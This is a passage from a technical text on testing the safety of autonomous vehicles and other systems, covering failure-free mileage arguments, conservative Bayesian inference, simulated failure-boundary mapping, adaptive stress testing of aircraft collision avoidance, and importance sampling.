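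Neither paper argues that a feasible period of operation would be enough for such targets. Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot quantify reliability at this level. They support the case for counting by arguing that each substitute depends on an assumption that the tester could check only by running the system for about as long as the original test. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing plants and vehicles so that they don't need near-perfect software. They cite a British nuclear guideline that forbids assuming safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, about 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure, which is a practical test.

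### The RAND calculation

Cars fall between these extremes. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no more deadly than cars with human drivers. Putting r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ into the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then.

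A single death lengthens the test. The tester must now choose n so that a car at the human rate would have only a 5% chance of causing one death or none:

e^(−rn) (1 + rn) = 0.05.

The solution is rn ≈ 4.74, or about 435 million miles, which would take the same fleet 20 years. The tester should decide beforehand how many deaths the test allows. If the tester plans for 275 million miles but extends the test to 435 million after a death, a car with the same death rate as human drivers gets two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

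The failure-free test also rejects many good cars. A car with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, requires observing (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the 100-car fleet.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before release. They called for other methods, pilot studies, and regulations that can change as evidence comes in.

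### Criticisms of the RAND figures

Strigini (2025) argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that RAND was asking what a developer can show before mass release. The post answers Derek Jones, who had called the 400-year figure "just silly" and calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones's arithmetic is right, and such a fleet would complete the 275 million miles in about five months, but there are no 100,000 cars on the road before mass release. Similarly, an airliner's record is easy to assess once it has been in service, but a regulator must judge a new type before it has a record. Commercial driverless taxis now accumulate miles much faster than RAND's imagined fleet, but only because regulators allowed them to operate without this kind of proof.

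Another criticism is that RAND counted deaths, which aren't independent events as the formula assumes, because one crash can kill several people. Counting fatal crashes instead makes little difference, since the United States had about 1.03 per 100 million miles in 2015, which would raise the requirement to 291 million miles.

The choice of roads matters more. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal crashes. If a developer tested a car no safer than a human driver for 275 million miles, all on interstates, the chance of recording no fatal crash would be nearly one in four. On a representative mix of roads, it would be one in 20. A mileage total is therefore weak evidence unless the test miles match the operational profile.

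The most promising way to shorten the test is to count milder events, which are more common. Kalra and Paddock give these distances for 95% confidence:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show a rate no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To estimate a rate at this level to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
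| To show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The argument for counting crashes is that a car that rarely crashes probably rarely kills anyone. That is reasonable, and a high crash rate is a good reason to stop a test. But the link between crashes and deaths may differ between human and machine drivers. A driverless car might avoid nearly every bump in a car park yet occasionally fail to brake for a lorry stopped on a motorway.

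Checking the link between crashes and deaths by counting again requires hundreds of millions of miles. Human drivers cause one death per roughly 174 reported crashes, so a tester would need about 520 crashes without a death to show that the car's crashes were no deadlier than theirs. At the human crash rate, that would take 275 million miles. If the car crashed half as often, its crashes could be twice as deadly without raising the overall death rate. The tester would then need only 260 crashes without a death, but they would take just as many miles to accumulate. Counting milder events shortens the test only if other evidence, such as impact speeds, supports their link to deaths.

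### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 95% in RAND's calculation means that a car at the human rate would pass the test one time in 20, not that a car that passes has a 95% chance of being safe enough. To calculate the second probability, an assessor can use Bayesian inference. This starts with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each failure rate was before the test, and revises it using the results. When a test produces few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on the prior, which assessors can seldom justify in full.

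*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the earlier evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed, and the assessor reports only that level of confidence.

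In the main example, the assessor is 90% confident before any road test that a car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, with a death rate of at most ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. This confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified separately. The assessor wants to establish the much weaker claim that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, r = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

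The least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at ε, the worst rate that fits the assessor's belief, and the other 10% just above r. Much higher rates would be less damaging to the claim, because a clean record would soon rule them out. A car barely over the limit is the hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the claim are

(0.9 / 0.1) × e^((r − ε)n).

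Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, so

n = ln(19/9) / (r − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor had started with only 10% confidence, the figure would be 476 million. The two methods give the same figure when the prior confidence is close to 50%, and at 95% the assessor needs no road test. The saving comes entirely from the earlier evidence, so the result is only as reliable as the argument for the initial 90%. Strigini accepts that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence an assessor can justify before it.

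A death raises the required mileage much more here than in RAND's calculation. Zhao, Salako and colleagues assume that no car can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. After one death, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at that floor. A death would be almost impossible at so low a rate, so it is strong evidence against the belief that the car was good. By their formula, the requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, or to about 920 million if the floor is 10⁻¹² instead.

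Later work has made the method more general and shown how it can mislead. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the lowest probability that software will handle its next m demands, given its past successes and failures and a partly specified prior. They stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim. An assessor who finds the worst prior for one claim and reuses it for another may get an answer that is too optimistic. They also report earlier findings that small departures from independence can change the results significantly. Miles driven on the road are not independent, partly because bad weather can affect many in a row.

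### When the software or the roads change

All these calculations assume that the evidence comes from the same system whose reliability is being assessed. Over 12.5 years, a developer would update a car's software many times. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that it could make the system worse by any amount. Discarding the old record after every update would be safe, but the developer might then never build up a record long enough to be useful.

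Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended their method to calculate how much of the old record an assessor can reuse. Suppose the car in the example has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and the developer wants to make the same claim about a second city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs another 19 million miles there, and at 80% confidence it needs about another 170 million. The same figures apply to a new software version on the same roads.

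The last figure is more than the 69 million miles required in the first city. One reason is that the assessor had strong prior evidence about the car's safety in the first city but only a comparison for the second. The 20% doubt also allows for the possibility that the car is almost perfect in the first city and just over the limit in the second, and no amount of driving in the first city can provide evidence against that.

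Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. They are 90% confident that summer is no worse, because dangerous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 from winter raises the guaranteed confidence from about 84% to 90%. By their estimate, the 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 new summer ones. The software stays the same in this example, and it may be harder to justify similar confidence that a software update is no worse.

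### What a count leaves out

A count of failures doesn't show the conditions in which they occur, so it cannot distinguish vehicle A from vehicle B. A tester can keep separate counts for different conditions, but the required mileage grows quickly. If 5% of driving takes place in rain, showing that a car meets the human death rate in the rain takes 275 million rainy miles, or 5.5 billion miles in total.

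Even the overall count can mislead if the records don't distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a driverless car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. They show that when a log doesn't record which type of failure occurred, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion.

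Advocates of counting can reply that an insurer who wants to know how many people a fleet will kill next year needs the fatality rate, and needs a map of where the car fails only if conditions are about to change. An engineer trying to repair the car needs to know what it does badly. A record of 275 million miles without a death would be excellent evidence of safety, but it would give the engineer no fatal crashes to learn from.

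### Running a system before anyone knows it is safe

A car that is as dangerous as a human driver will cause three deaths on average in 275 million miles. If it is ten times as dangerous, the first death will come after about 9 million miles on average. The test therefore exposes the public to the risk it is meant to measure.

Developers reduce this risk by putting a trained driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. But the test then measures the car and driver together, and the developer has to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue that the trend in takeovers is useful for planning but should not be the basis of safety decisions. Takeovers may become less frequent because the car has improved, or because its drivers have become more willing to leave it alone.

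Another answer is to release the system in stages. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to keep the risk acceptable at each stage and to use safe operation so far as grounds for expanding its use. The assessor tries to show only that an accident is unlikely during the next, limited period, rather than prove lifetime safety at the start.

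Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows why a clean record alone cannot justify this. After a million miles without a death, and with no other evidence, the chance of completing the next 100,000 without one is 91%, but the chance of reaching 275 million is one in 275, whether the fleet grows in one step or in hundreds. Small steps let the operator stop after the first death, before many more cars are on the road. To make that first death unlikely, the operator needs good evidence before the first mile. Much of it will have to come from simulation, where importance sampling can estimate low failure rates with far fewer runs.

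## The case for mapping the failure boundary in simulation

A crash in a simulator uses up only computing time, so testers can look for failures deliberately instead of waiting for them. Advocates of mapping look for the conditions under which the system starts to fail. A map of those conditions can help engineers repair the system and operators decide when to launch.

A single score can hide even a basic fault. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested driving programs in the CARLA simulator on a gap between two parked cars, at twelve widths from 3.64 metres down to zero. CARLA's usual score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. At the four narrowest widths, where the right action was to stop, the program SimLingo hit the cars in all twelve runs and averaged 52.2 points. Three programs that stopped every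 time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6.

Bulat and colleagues also estimated two boundaries for each program, the width at which it attempts the gap half the time and the width at which it gets through without contact half the time. For TFv6, one of the programs that stopped, they are nearly equal, at 2.82 and 2.84 metres. SimLingo attempts the gap at every width but needs about 3.38 metres to get through without contact half the time. Its main fault is therefore in deciding whether to go.

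### Why test near the boundary

Military test ranges can run very few live tests of each vehicle. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017) argue in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* that the most informative tests are those close to the boundary between success and failure. Another run adds little information where a vehicle almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

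Information theory gives a rough measure of how much more a tester learns from some runs than from others. Suppose the vehicle is deterministic and the tester is already 99% sure that it will succeed in a particular current. A run there yields 0.08 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A run in a current where the tester considers success and failure equally likely yields a full bit, about twelve times as much. Such currents lie near the suspected boundary or in unexplored parts of the test space, so a good search has to cover both.

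The argument is weaker when runs of the same scenario can end differently. At p(x) = 0.5, even a tester who has mapped the boundary perfectly cannot predict a run's outcome better than chance, which is one reason noise hampers adaptive searches.

Mullins also argues for boundary tests over traditional testing under the worst conditions. A vehicle may have failure boundaries in mild conditions that no worst-case test would reveal. Tests near a boundary are also the most sensitive to software changes, which makes them useful for comparing versions.

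### How RAPT chooses its tests

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), built at APL for naval test ranges, automates this search. In an early example, a simulated underwater vehicle had to cross a two-kilometre area containing three square obstacles, reach a goal, and get to a recovery point before its battery ran out. The tester first defines the test space, here the six parameters that give the east and north positions of the three obstacles. The tester also chooses how to score each run, in this case with one pass/fail score for reaching the goal and another for reaching the recovery point, which gives four possible outcomes.

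RAPT then runs a first batch of randomly chosen tests and fits a surrogate model to the results. The original surrogate was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the unknown scores as random quantities, with stronger correlations between tests that are closer together. From the tests already run, the model calculates a predicted score μ(x) for any other point and a standard deviation σ(x) that measures the prediction's uncertainty. This uncertainty grows with distance from the tested points, where it is zero if the system is deterministic.

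RAPT uses both numbers to choose the next tests. It generates a large set of random candidates and calculates for each

I(x) = |∇μ(x)|^g · σ(x)^v,

where |∇μ(x)| is the steepness of the predicted score at x. The candidates with the highest values form the next batch. A steep slope suggests a boundary, and a high uncertainty means that there are no tests nearby. The tester sets the powers g and v. Raising g concentrates tests on suspected boundaries, and raising v spreads them out.

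For example, suppose the sensor-placing vehicle succeeded in a current of 4 metres per second, which we score as −1, and failed at 6 metres per second, which we score as +1. Let the correlation between the scores at speeds x and x′ be exp(−|x − x′|/2), and set g and v to 1. Before any tests, the model predicts a score of 0 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Candidate current | Predicted score | Uncertainty σ | Steepness | I(x) |
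|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| 8 m/s | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

The prediction is less certain at 8 metres per second, but it changes much faster at 5. The formula has its maximum at exactly 5, so the next test is at 5, the same point bisection would give. Unlike bisection, the formula works with six parameters.

A sailor would expect a vehicle that fails at 6 metres per second to fail at 8 as well, but the model predicts a low score at 8 because it contains no physics and drifts back towards its starting guess of 0 away from the data. Another limitation, as *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out, is that a Gaussian process's uncertainty depends on where the tests are, not on their results. With the correlation rule fixed, a surprising failure makes the predicted score steeper nearby, but σ is the same as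 it would be after any other result at that point.

RAPT refits the surrogate after each batch and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. It then groups the tests by outcome. With pass/fail scores, each combination of scores forms a group; with continuous scores, such as the closest distance to the goal, a clustering algorithm groups similar results. A second algorithm splits each group into connected regions, because the same outcome may occur in separate parts of the test space. Finally, RAPT extracts the closest boundary pairs for an engineer to examine.

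### Results on artificial functions

The computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies it by eight. Mullins therefore developed a search that needs less computation. It ranks each candidate by multiplying the variation in the scores of the nearest completed tests by their average distance from the candidate, again raising each factor to an adjustable power. As before, a candidate ranks highly if the nearest tests have differing scores and are far away.

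Mullins compared the searches on artificial functions with known boundaries. The table shows how many tests each search needed to cover 90% of the boundaries of one function, which had three inputs and five possible outcomes.

| Search | Tests needed for 90% coverage |
|---|---|
| Evenly spread tests (Sobol) | 26,200 |
| Gaussian process | 21,300 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12,100 |

The nearest-neighbour search more than halved the number of tests, while the Gaussian process reduced it by about a fifth. LOLA-Voronoi, an established adaptive method, did little better than evenly spread tests. Mullins attributes this to the method being designed to build a surrogate that is accurate everywhere, which means it runs many tests far from any boundary.

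All three inputs mattered in that function, but a real mission usually has some parameters with little or no effect. When Mullins added up to ten irrelevant inputs, the share of tests that the nearest-neighbour search placed near a boundary fell by about 90%, and the search became no better than spreading tests evenly. An irrelevant input contributes as much to the distance between two tests as a relevant one, so tests with similar relevant inputs can appear far apart.

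Mullins corrects for this by estimating how much each input affects the outcome and shrinking the scale of those with little effect. The estimate comes from a classification tree, a model that predicts outcomes by splitting the tests on one input at a time. With this correction, the same irrelevant inputs reduce the search's precision by only about 15%.

### The 18-parameter mission

Mullins used the corrected nearest-neighbour search on the 18-parameter underwater mission. A Gaussian process was not feasible because its table of correlations between all pairs of tests would have had more than 700 billion entries. The mission required the vehicle to visit three areas in order of priority, surface in a transmission zone during a set time window, and return without hitting an obstacle or entering a forbidden region. The search produced about 883,000 valid runs, compared with 850,000 from the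 Sobol design.

The search found more of the rarer transitions between outcomes. Nearly every kind of transition became at least 50% more common among the boundary pairs, while the share of the most common kind fell by 20%. But the tests' mean distance from the boundary fell by only about 10%, so two tests that looked close could still start 27 minutes apart.

Even a 10% reduction is hard to achieve by brute force in 18 dimensions, because the typical distance between evenly spread tests shrinks with the 18th root of their number. Reducing it by 10% takes about 6.7 times as many tests. By that rough measure, matching the search's result would take more than five million evenly spread runs. Halving the distance would take 262,144 times as many runs, far more than any search of this kind is likely to save.

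Some of the boundary pairs were still useful. In one pair, the vehicle followed the same path in both runs until it reached a long barrier, which it got around in only one run. The navigation software treats obstacles as repelling the vehicle and the goal as attracting it, and a vehicle steered this way can get stuck where the two forces balance. Engineers already knew of this weakness, but the pair showed them an arrangement of obstacles that triggers it.

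Another pair of runs, with different transmission windows, showed a less obvious interaction. In both runs, the vehicle failed to find a way past the barriers and left for the transmission zone. With the shorter window, it left earlier and so had enough fuel to complete its mission afterwards, but it then became trapped between the barriers and the forbidden region and had to cross the region to get home, which made the run unsafe. With the longer window, the vehicle stayed safe but did not complete its mission.

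Mullins reached this diagnosis by elimination. Several other parameters differed between the two runs, but the vehicle never came near the obstacles that had moved most. A tester could confirm the diagnosis by repeating one run with only the window changed. Pairs of runs like this also gave the test range a shortlist of scenarios for a later sea trial.

### Searching for a chosen failure probability

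RAPT looks for any sharp change in performance. An operator may instead want to know where the failure probability crosses a threshold, such as c = 0.05. Finding this boundary is called level-set estimation. *Robust Transfer Learning for Active Level Set Estimation* (2024) cites earlier work on this problem by Bryan, Nichol and colleagues (2005) and by Gotovos, Casati and colleagues (2013).

One common algorithm, described in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, uses a Gaussian process to calculate a confidence interval for each candidate point. It classifies a point as failing if the whole interval lies above the threshold, and as safe if the whole interval lies below it. Points whose intervals contain the threshold remain undecided, and the algorithm picks its next tests from among them.

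It often takes fewer runs to tell which side of a threshold a point is on than to measure its failure probability, p(x). Suppose the sensor-placing vehicle fails five times out of ten in a current of 5 metres per second. Estimating p(x) to within 0.05 would take 385 runs. But if p(x) were only at the threshold of 0.05, five or more failures would occur in about one in 16,000 sets of ten runs, so the tester can safely put that current on the failing side. This advantage disappears close to the boundary. At 3.5 metres per second, where the worked example has a failure probability of 6.7%, it would take about 850 runs to distinguish that figure from 5% using results from that point alone.

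Standard level-set methods assume that each test measures the quantity of interest, but a tester usually sees only a pass or a fail. Psychologists face the same problem when they look for the faintest light or sound a person can detect, since each trial gives only a yes or a no. *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation* (2022) adapts level-set methods to yes-or-no data. The adapted method chooses each test by calculating how much the result would change the surrogate. In simulations, choosing tests this way was critical for finding thresholds accurately when many conditions varied.

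### Turning a map into a failure rate

Advocates of counting object that a map does not show how often the system will fail. The reply is to combine it with the operational profile. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do this with a Gaussian process that predicts the probability of failure at each point. Each round of their method adds three tests:

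- one where the surrogate is most uncertain, to explore the test space
- one where the predicted probability is close to 0.5, to refine the boundary
- one drawn from the predicted failure region, with likelier conditions chosen more often

The first two choices also favour conditions that are common in use, but this preference fades as testing continues. At the end, the method lays a fine grid over the test space and estimates the overall failure rate as

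Σ π(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σ π(xᵢ),

where ĝ(xᵢ) is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure at grid point xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Evaluating the surrogate is cheap, so the grid can have 250,000 points even if the tester ran the real system only a few hundred times.

Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of descent and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a failure whenever the network did not detect the runway. Of 999 tests, 571 were failures. The estimated failure rate, weighted by the operational profile, was 0.58%, and it had settled after just over 400 tests. Drawing 999 tests at random from the profile would have produced about six failures. At the time, the method was being used to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft by the US Federal Aviation Administration.

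The true failure rate of the runway detector is unknown, so the evidence for the method's accuracy comes from artificial problems. On two of them, the method's error was below 1% after 999 tests. The same surrogate had errors of 17% to 58% when fitted to evenly spread or random tests. On a third problem, evenly spread tests also brought the error below 1%.

Another experiment supports part of the objection. Moss and colleagues ran each version of the method five times, with 90 tests per run, on a test space with two separate failure regions.

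| How the method chose its tests | Average error in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4.4% |
| Failure-region tests only | 22% |
| Boundary refinement only | 94% |
| All three | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement alone classified 96% of the test space correctly, but its estimate of the failure rate was almost useless because, without exploration, the search tends to concentrate on the first failure region it finds. Exploration alone did nearly as well as the full method, and five repetitions are too few to draw firm conclusions from the difference. However, the full method found failures in 30% of its tests, compared with 4% for exploration alone, which is useful to engineers who need examples to study.

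The cut-off in the grid formula also assumes that each point either always fails or never fails. For vehicle A, which fails on 1% of its runs in all conditions, the formula would give a failure rate of zero. For systems whose outcomes vary between runs, Moss and colleagues instead calculate the rate from the observed results, using importance sampling.

A map is more useful than a count when operating conditions change, because the tester can reweight it with the new operational profile without any new runs. For example, the tester could calculate how often vehicle B would fail in rougher waters. The result is reliable only if the map is accurate in the conditions that have become common, and a search that favoured the old profile may have included few tests in those conditions.

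The rate also depends on the profile. Moss and colleagues assumed simple bell curves for the angle and distance of the approach, and warn that their figures depend largely on this choice. Very low failure rates are even harder to estimate, because if the surrogate is wrong about conditions that make up 0.1% of use, the estimate can be off by 0.1 percentage points. That error would be tolerable for a detector that fails 0.58% of the time, but not for a system that should fail at most once in a million runs.

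### Reusing a surrogate on a new system

Building a new surrogate for every system takes a lot of work, so testers try to reuse old ones. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how close a drone will come to an obstacle, uses it to screen many candidate tests, and simulates only the most promising. The study examines how well such a network works on missions other than the one it was trained on. Reuse is harder when the system is new, because it may fail under different conditions.

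Intelligent Resilience Testing, which Yang and colleagues introduced in December 2025, starts with a surrogate, a neural network trained on the failures of a similar system, and corrects it while testing the new one. "Resilience" here refers to the method's ability to adapt to different systems, but the method does not measure breadth, margin or recovery. In most tests, it draws conditions from the operational profile until the network predicts a failure probability above a threshold, usually 0.5, and then tests the new system under those conditions. In a fixed share of tests, such as 20%, it uses the first conditions it draws, whatever the prediction, so that it can still reach every failure region. After every 5,000 tests, it trains the network further on the new results.

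This fine-tuning requires a lot of data because the network has many parameters. When less data is available, Yang and colleagues combine three surrogates trained on different systems and adjust only the weight given to each. They use importance sampling to correct for the choice of tests. The table shows average precision in three simulated tasks. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the surrogate is better at ranking real failures above successes.

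| Task | Old surrogate, before testing | Fine-tuned, 10,000 tests | Reweighted mixture, 10,000 tests | Fine-tuned, 150,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents hunting a fourth | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.146 | 0.156 |
| Three agents navigating together | 0.119 | 0.213 | 0.541 | 0.592 |
| Two-legged walking | 0.182 | 0.208 | 0.223 | 0.267 |

Fine-tuning improved the surrogate in every task, though only the navigation result is good in absolute terms. The mixture seems to do much better on a small budget, but one of its three surrogates had been trained on the system under test. With equal weights, before any testing, the mixture already scored 0.129, 0.468 and 0.195. Most of its lead over the old surrogate therefore came from including that model, which a tester facing a new system would not have. The experiment mainly shows that the method can identify such a model when the mixture includes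 one.

The corrected surrogate can also miss more failures than the original. In the hunting task, fine-tuning raised the share of predicted failures that were real from 6% to 25%, but the share of all failures that the network predicted fell from 56% to 24%. The same happened in the walking task, while in the navigation task both figures improved. When most tests are run where the surrogate predicts failures, it gets better at recognising the kinds already found. This suits a developer who wants many examples quickly, but a complete map requires choosing more of the tests at random.

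*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) provides some evidence that a surrogate-guided search can find failures specific to a new system. The search tests the new system alongside a cheaper proxy. Limited to 70 tests on one set of robot tasks, it found cases that the new system failed and the proxy passed.

### Choosing the conditions to vary

The harder objection to mapping is that the tester must choose the parameters. Unlike a count of failures in ordinary use, a map covers only the conditions the tester included.

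Bulat and colleagues show how much an omitted condition can matter. They measured the narrowest gap that each driving program could pass cleanly in two settings, one with two parked cars as obstacles and the other with a vending machine and some street barriers.

| Driving program | Between parked cars | Between vending machine and barriers |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 3.38 m | 2.44 m |
| BridgeDrive | 2.90 m | 2.77 m |
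| TFv6 | 2.84 m | 2.69 m |
| TF++ | 2.79 m | 2.69 m |
| HiP-AD | 2.51 m | 2.85 m |

SimLingo needed the widest gap of the five programs in the first setting and the narrowest in the second, while the reverse was true of HiP-AD. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only three runs at each width, but a tester who varied gap width only with parked cars would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both programs.

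Sometimes the tester varies a property that isn't causing the failure. In one test, a vending machine and two bins stuck out into the road by varying amounts, and TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs. It sometimes refused even when nothing blocked the lane, and it passed cleanly every time only when the objects stuck out furthest. Bulat and colleagues suspect that it was reacting to the clutter rather than the size of the obstruction. In another test, they kept the obstruction at half a metre and changed only the object. TFv6 refused to pass in two of three runs each for a vending machine and a plastic chair, but in none for twelve other objects.

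Advocates of mapping can reply that a tester who is unsure about a parameter should include it. With Mullins's sensitivity correction, extra parameters add much less work, since the search learns to ignore those that have no effect. This helps with conditions the tester has thought of.

Simulation results sometimes reveal a condition that nobody thought to test. If the APL team had let the start time vary without recording it as a parameter, the boundary caused by the tide would have appeared as an unexplained band of mixed successes and failures. An engineer could then search the logs for a quantity that separates the successes from the failures and add it to the test space. But this works only if the condition varies in the simulator. If the simulated sea had no tides, no search of the test space could have found that boundary.

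## The case for seeking rare failures and estimating their probability

The failure boundary cannot be fully mapped when conditions keep changing during a run. All the conditions in Mullins's 18-parameter mission were set at the start. But if a gust or a sensor error can take a new value every second, each second adds dimensions to the test space. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) tested software that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground. They added an error to six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, so a single test had 1,200 parameters.

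Some testers try only to find the most likely failures, so that engineers can fix those first, and to estimate the system's total probability of failure. This takes less than a full map of the failure boundary, but it requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs. Here x is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, and the operational profile π(x) is its probability. If the sequence includes every source of randomness, the failure probability p(x) is either 0 or 1, as for a deterministic system.

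The likelihood of a failure matters because a thorough search can nearly always find one. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. No software could avoid that crash, and engineers would learn little from finding many more like it.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) is a search for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Its developers first used it on ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, the objective is to maximise

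π(x₁) × π(x₂) × … × π(x_T), subject to the run ending in failure,

where each factor is the probability of that disturbance given the state the simulation has reached.

In AST, a reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances and learns from a reward. At each step before the end, the reward is log π(xₜ), so an unlikely disturbance receives a lower reward than a likely one. A run that ends in failure receives a fixed bonus, and a run that ends safely receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, such as the closest distance between two aircraft. The penalty guides the program towards failure before it has found one. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the failure with the highest total reward is also the most probable.

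Suppose that one violent surge, with a chance of one in a million, would push the sensor-placing vehicle past its 50-metre limit. Three strong surges in a row, each with a chance of one in 50, would do the same. Their combined chance is one in 125,000, so AST ranks them above the violent surge. The negative natural logarithm of the probability, which AST minimises, is 11.7 for the three strong surges and 13.8 for the violent one.

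The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the testers could not see. Lee and colleagues therefore controlled the simulation through its seeds, the numbers that start its random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the search could replay the seeds that led to a promising moment, then try new ones from there.

A search for failures in the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, meaning the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. A second search, with three aircraft per encounter, found near collisions in 25 of 100. In some of these, all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. The developers already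 knew this could happen, because the aircraft coordinate in pairs, and they were working on the problem.

AST can also compare two systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X alongside TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, and searched for encounters that only one of them handled safely. The search found 28 runs in which ACAS X did worse and 39 in which TCAS did worse. These counts are not failure rates, because the runs came from a targeted search, but they agree with the results from 75 million simulated encounters, in which ACAS X had a 17% lower chance of a near collision than TCAS.

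### Why the likeliest failure is not enough

In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give two reasons to look for the most likely failure. It shows engineers something to fix, and no other failure can be more probable. The second reason holds only if the search has found the most likely failure overall, and they warn that it may settle on a local maximum.

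Even when a search correctly identifies the most likely failure, the overall probability of failure can be much higher than the probability of that one failure. If the most likely failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring per run, and a thousand others are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 2,000 runs.

AST's numbers are also easy to misread. When disturbances vary continuously, every exact sequence has probability zero, so AST reports a probability density instead. Lee and colleagues give a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near collision. In *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino warn that readers may take such figures as evidence of exceptionally low risk. A density depends on the units. Measuring a disturbance in centimetres instead of metres divides its density by 100 at every step without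 changing the risk.

To get a probability, the tester has to add up all the failures, including the countless near-copies of the likeliest one.

### Why random testing is slow

The simplest way to estimate the total is to draw runs at random from the operational profile and count the failures. If the failure probability is P, then n runs produce about nP failures, and the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of P, is roughly

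1 / √(nP).

Estimating the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes 100 failures. If the system fails once in 100,000 runs, that means 10 million runs. For 95% confidence that the estimate is within 10% of the true probability, the tester needs 384 failures, or about 38 million runs.

Simulation can be used to estimate the probability of rare failures, but it can take a lot of computing. Delecki and colleagues needed 2 billion runs and 520 days of computing to estimate the failure probability of a simulated lunar lander, 5.6 × 10⁻⁷, for use as a benchmark. A developer could not repeat this many runs after every software update.

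### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws runs from a chosen distribution q(x), under which failures are more common than under π(x), and estimates

P ≈ (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) π(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

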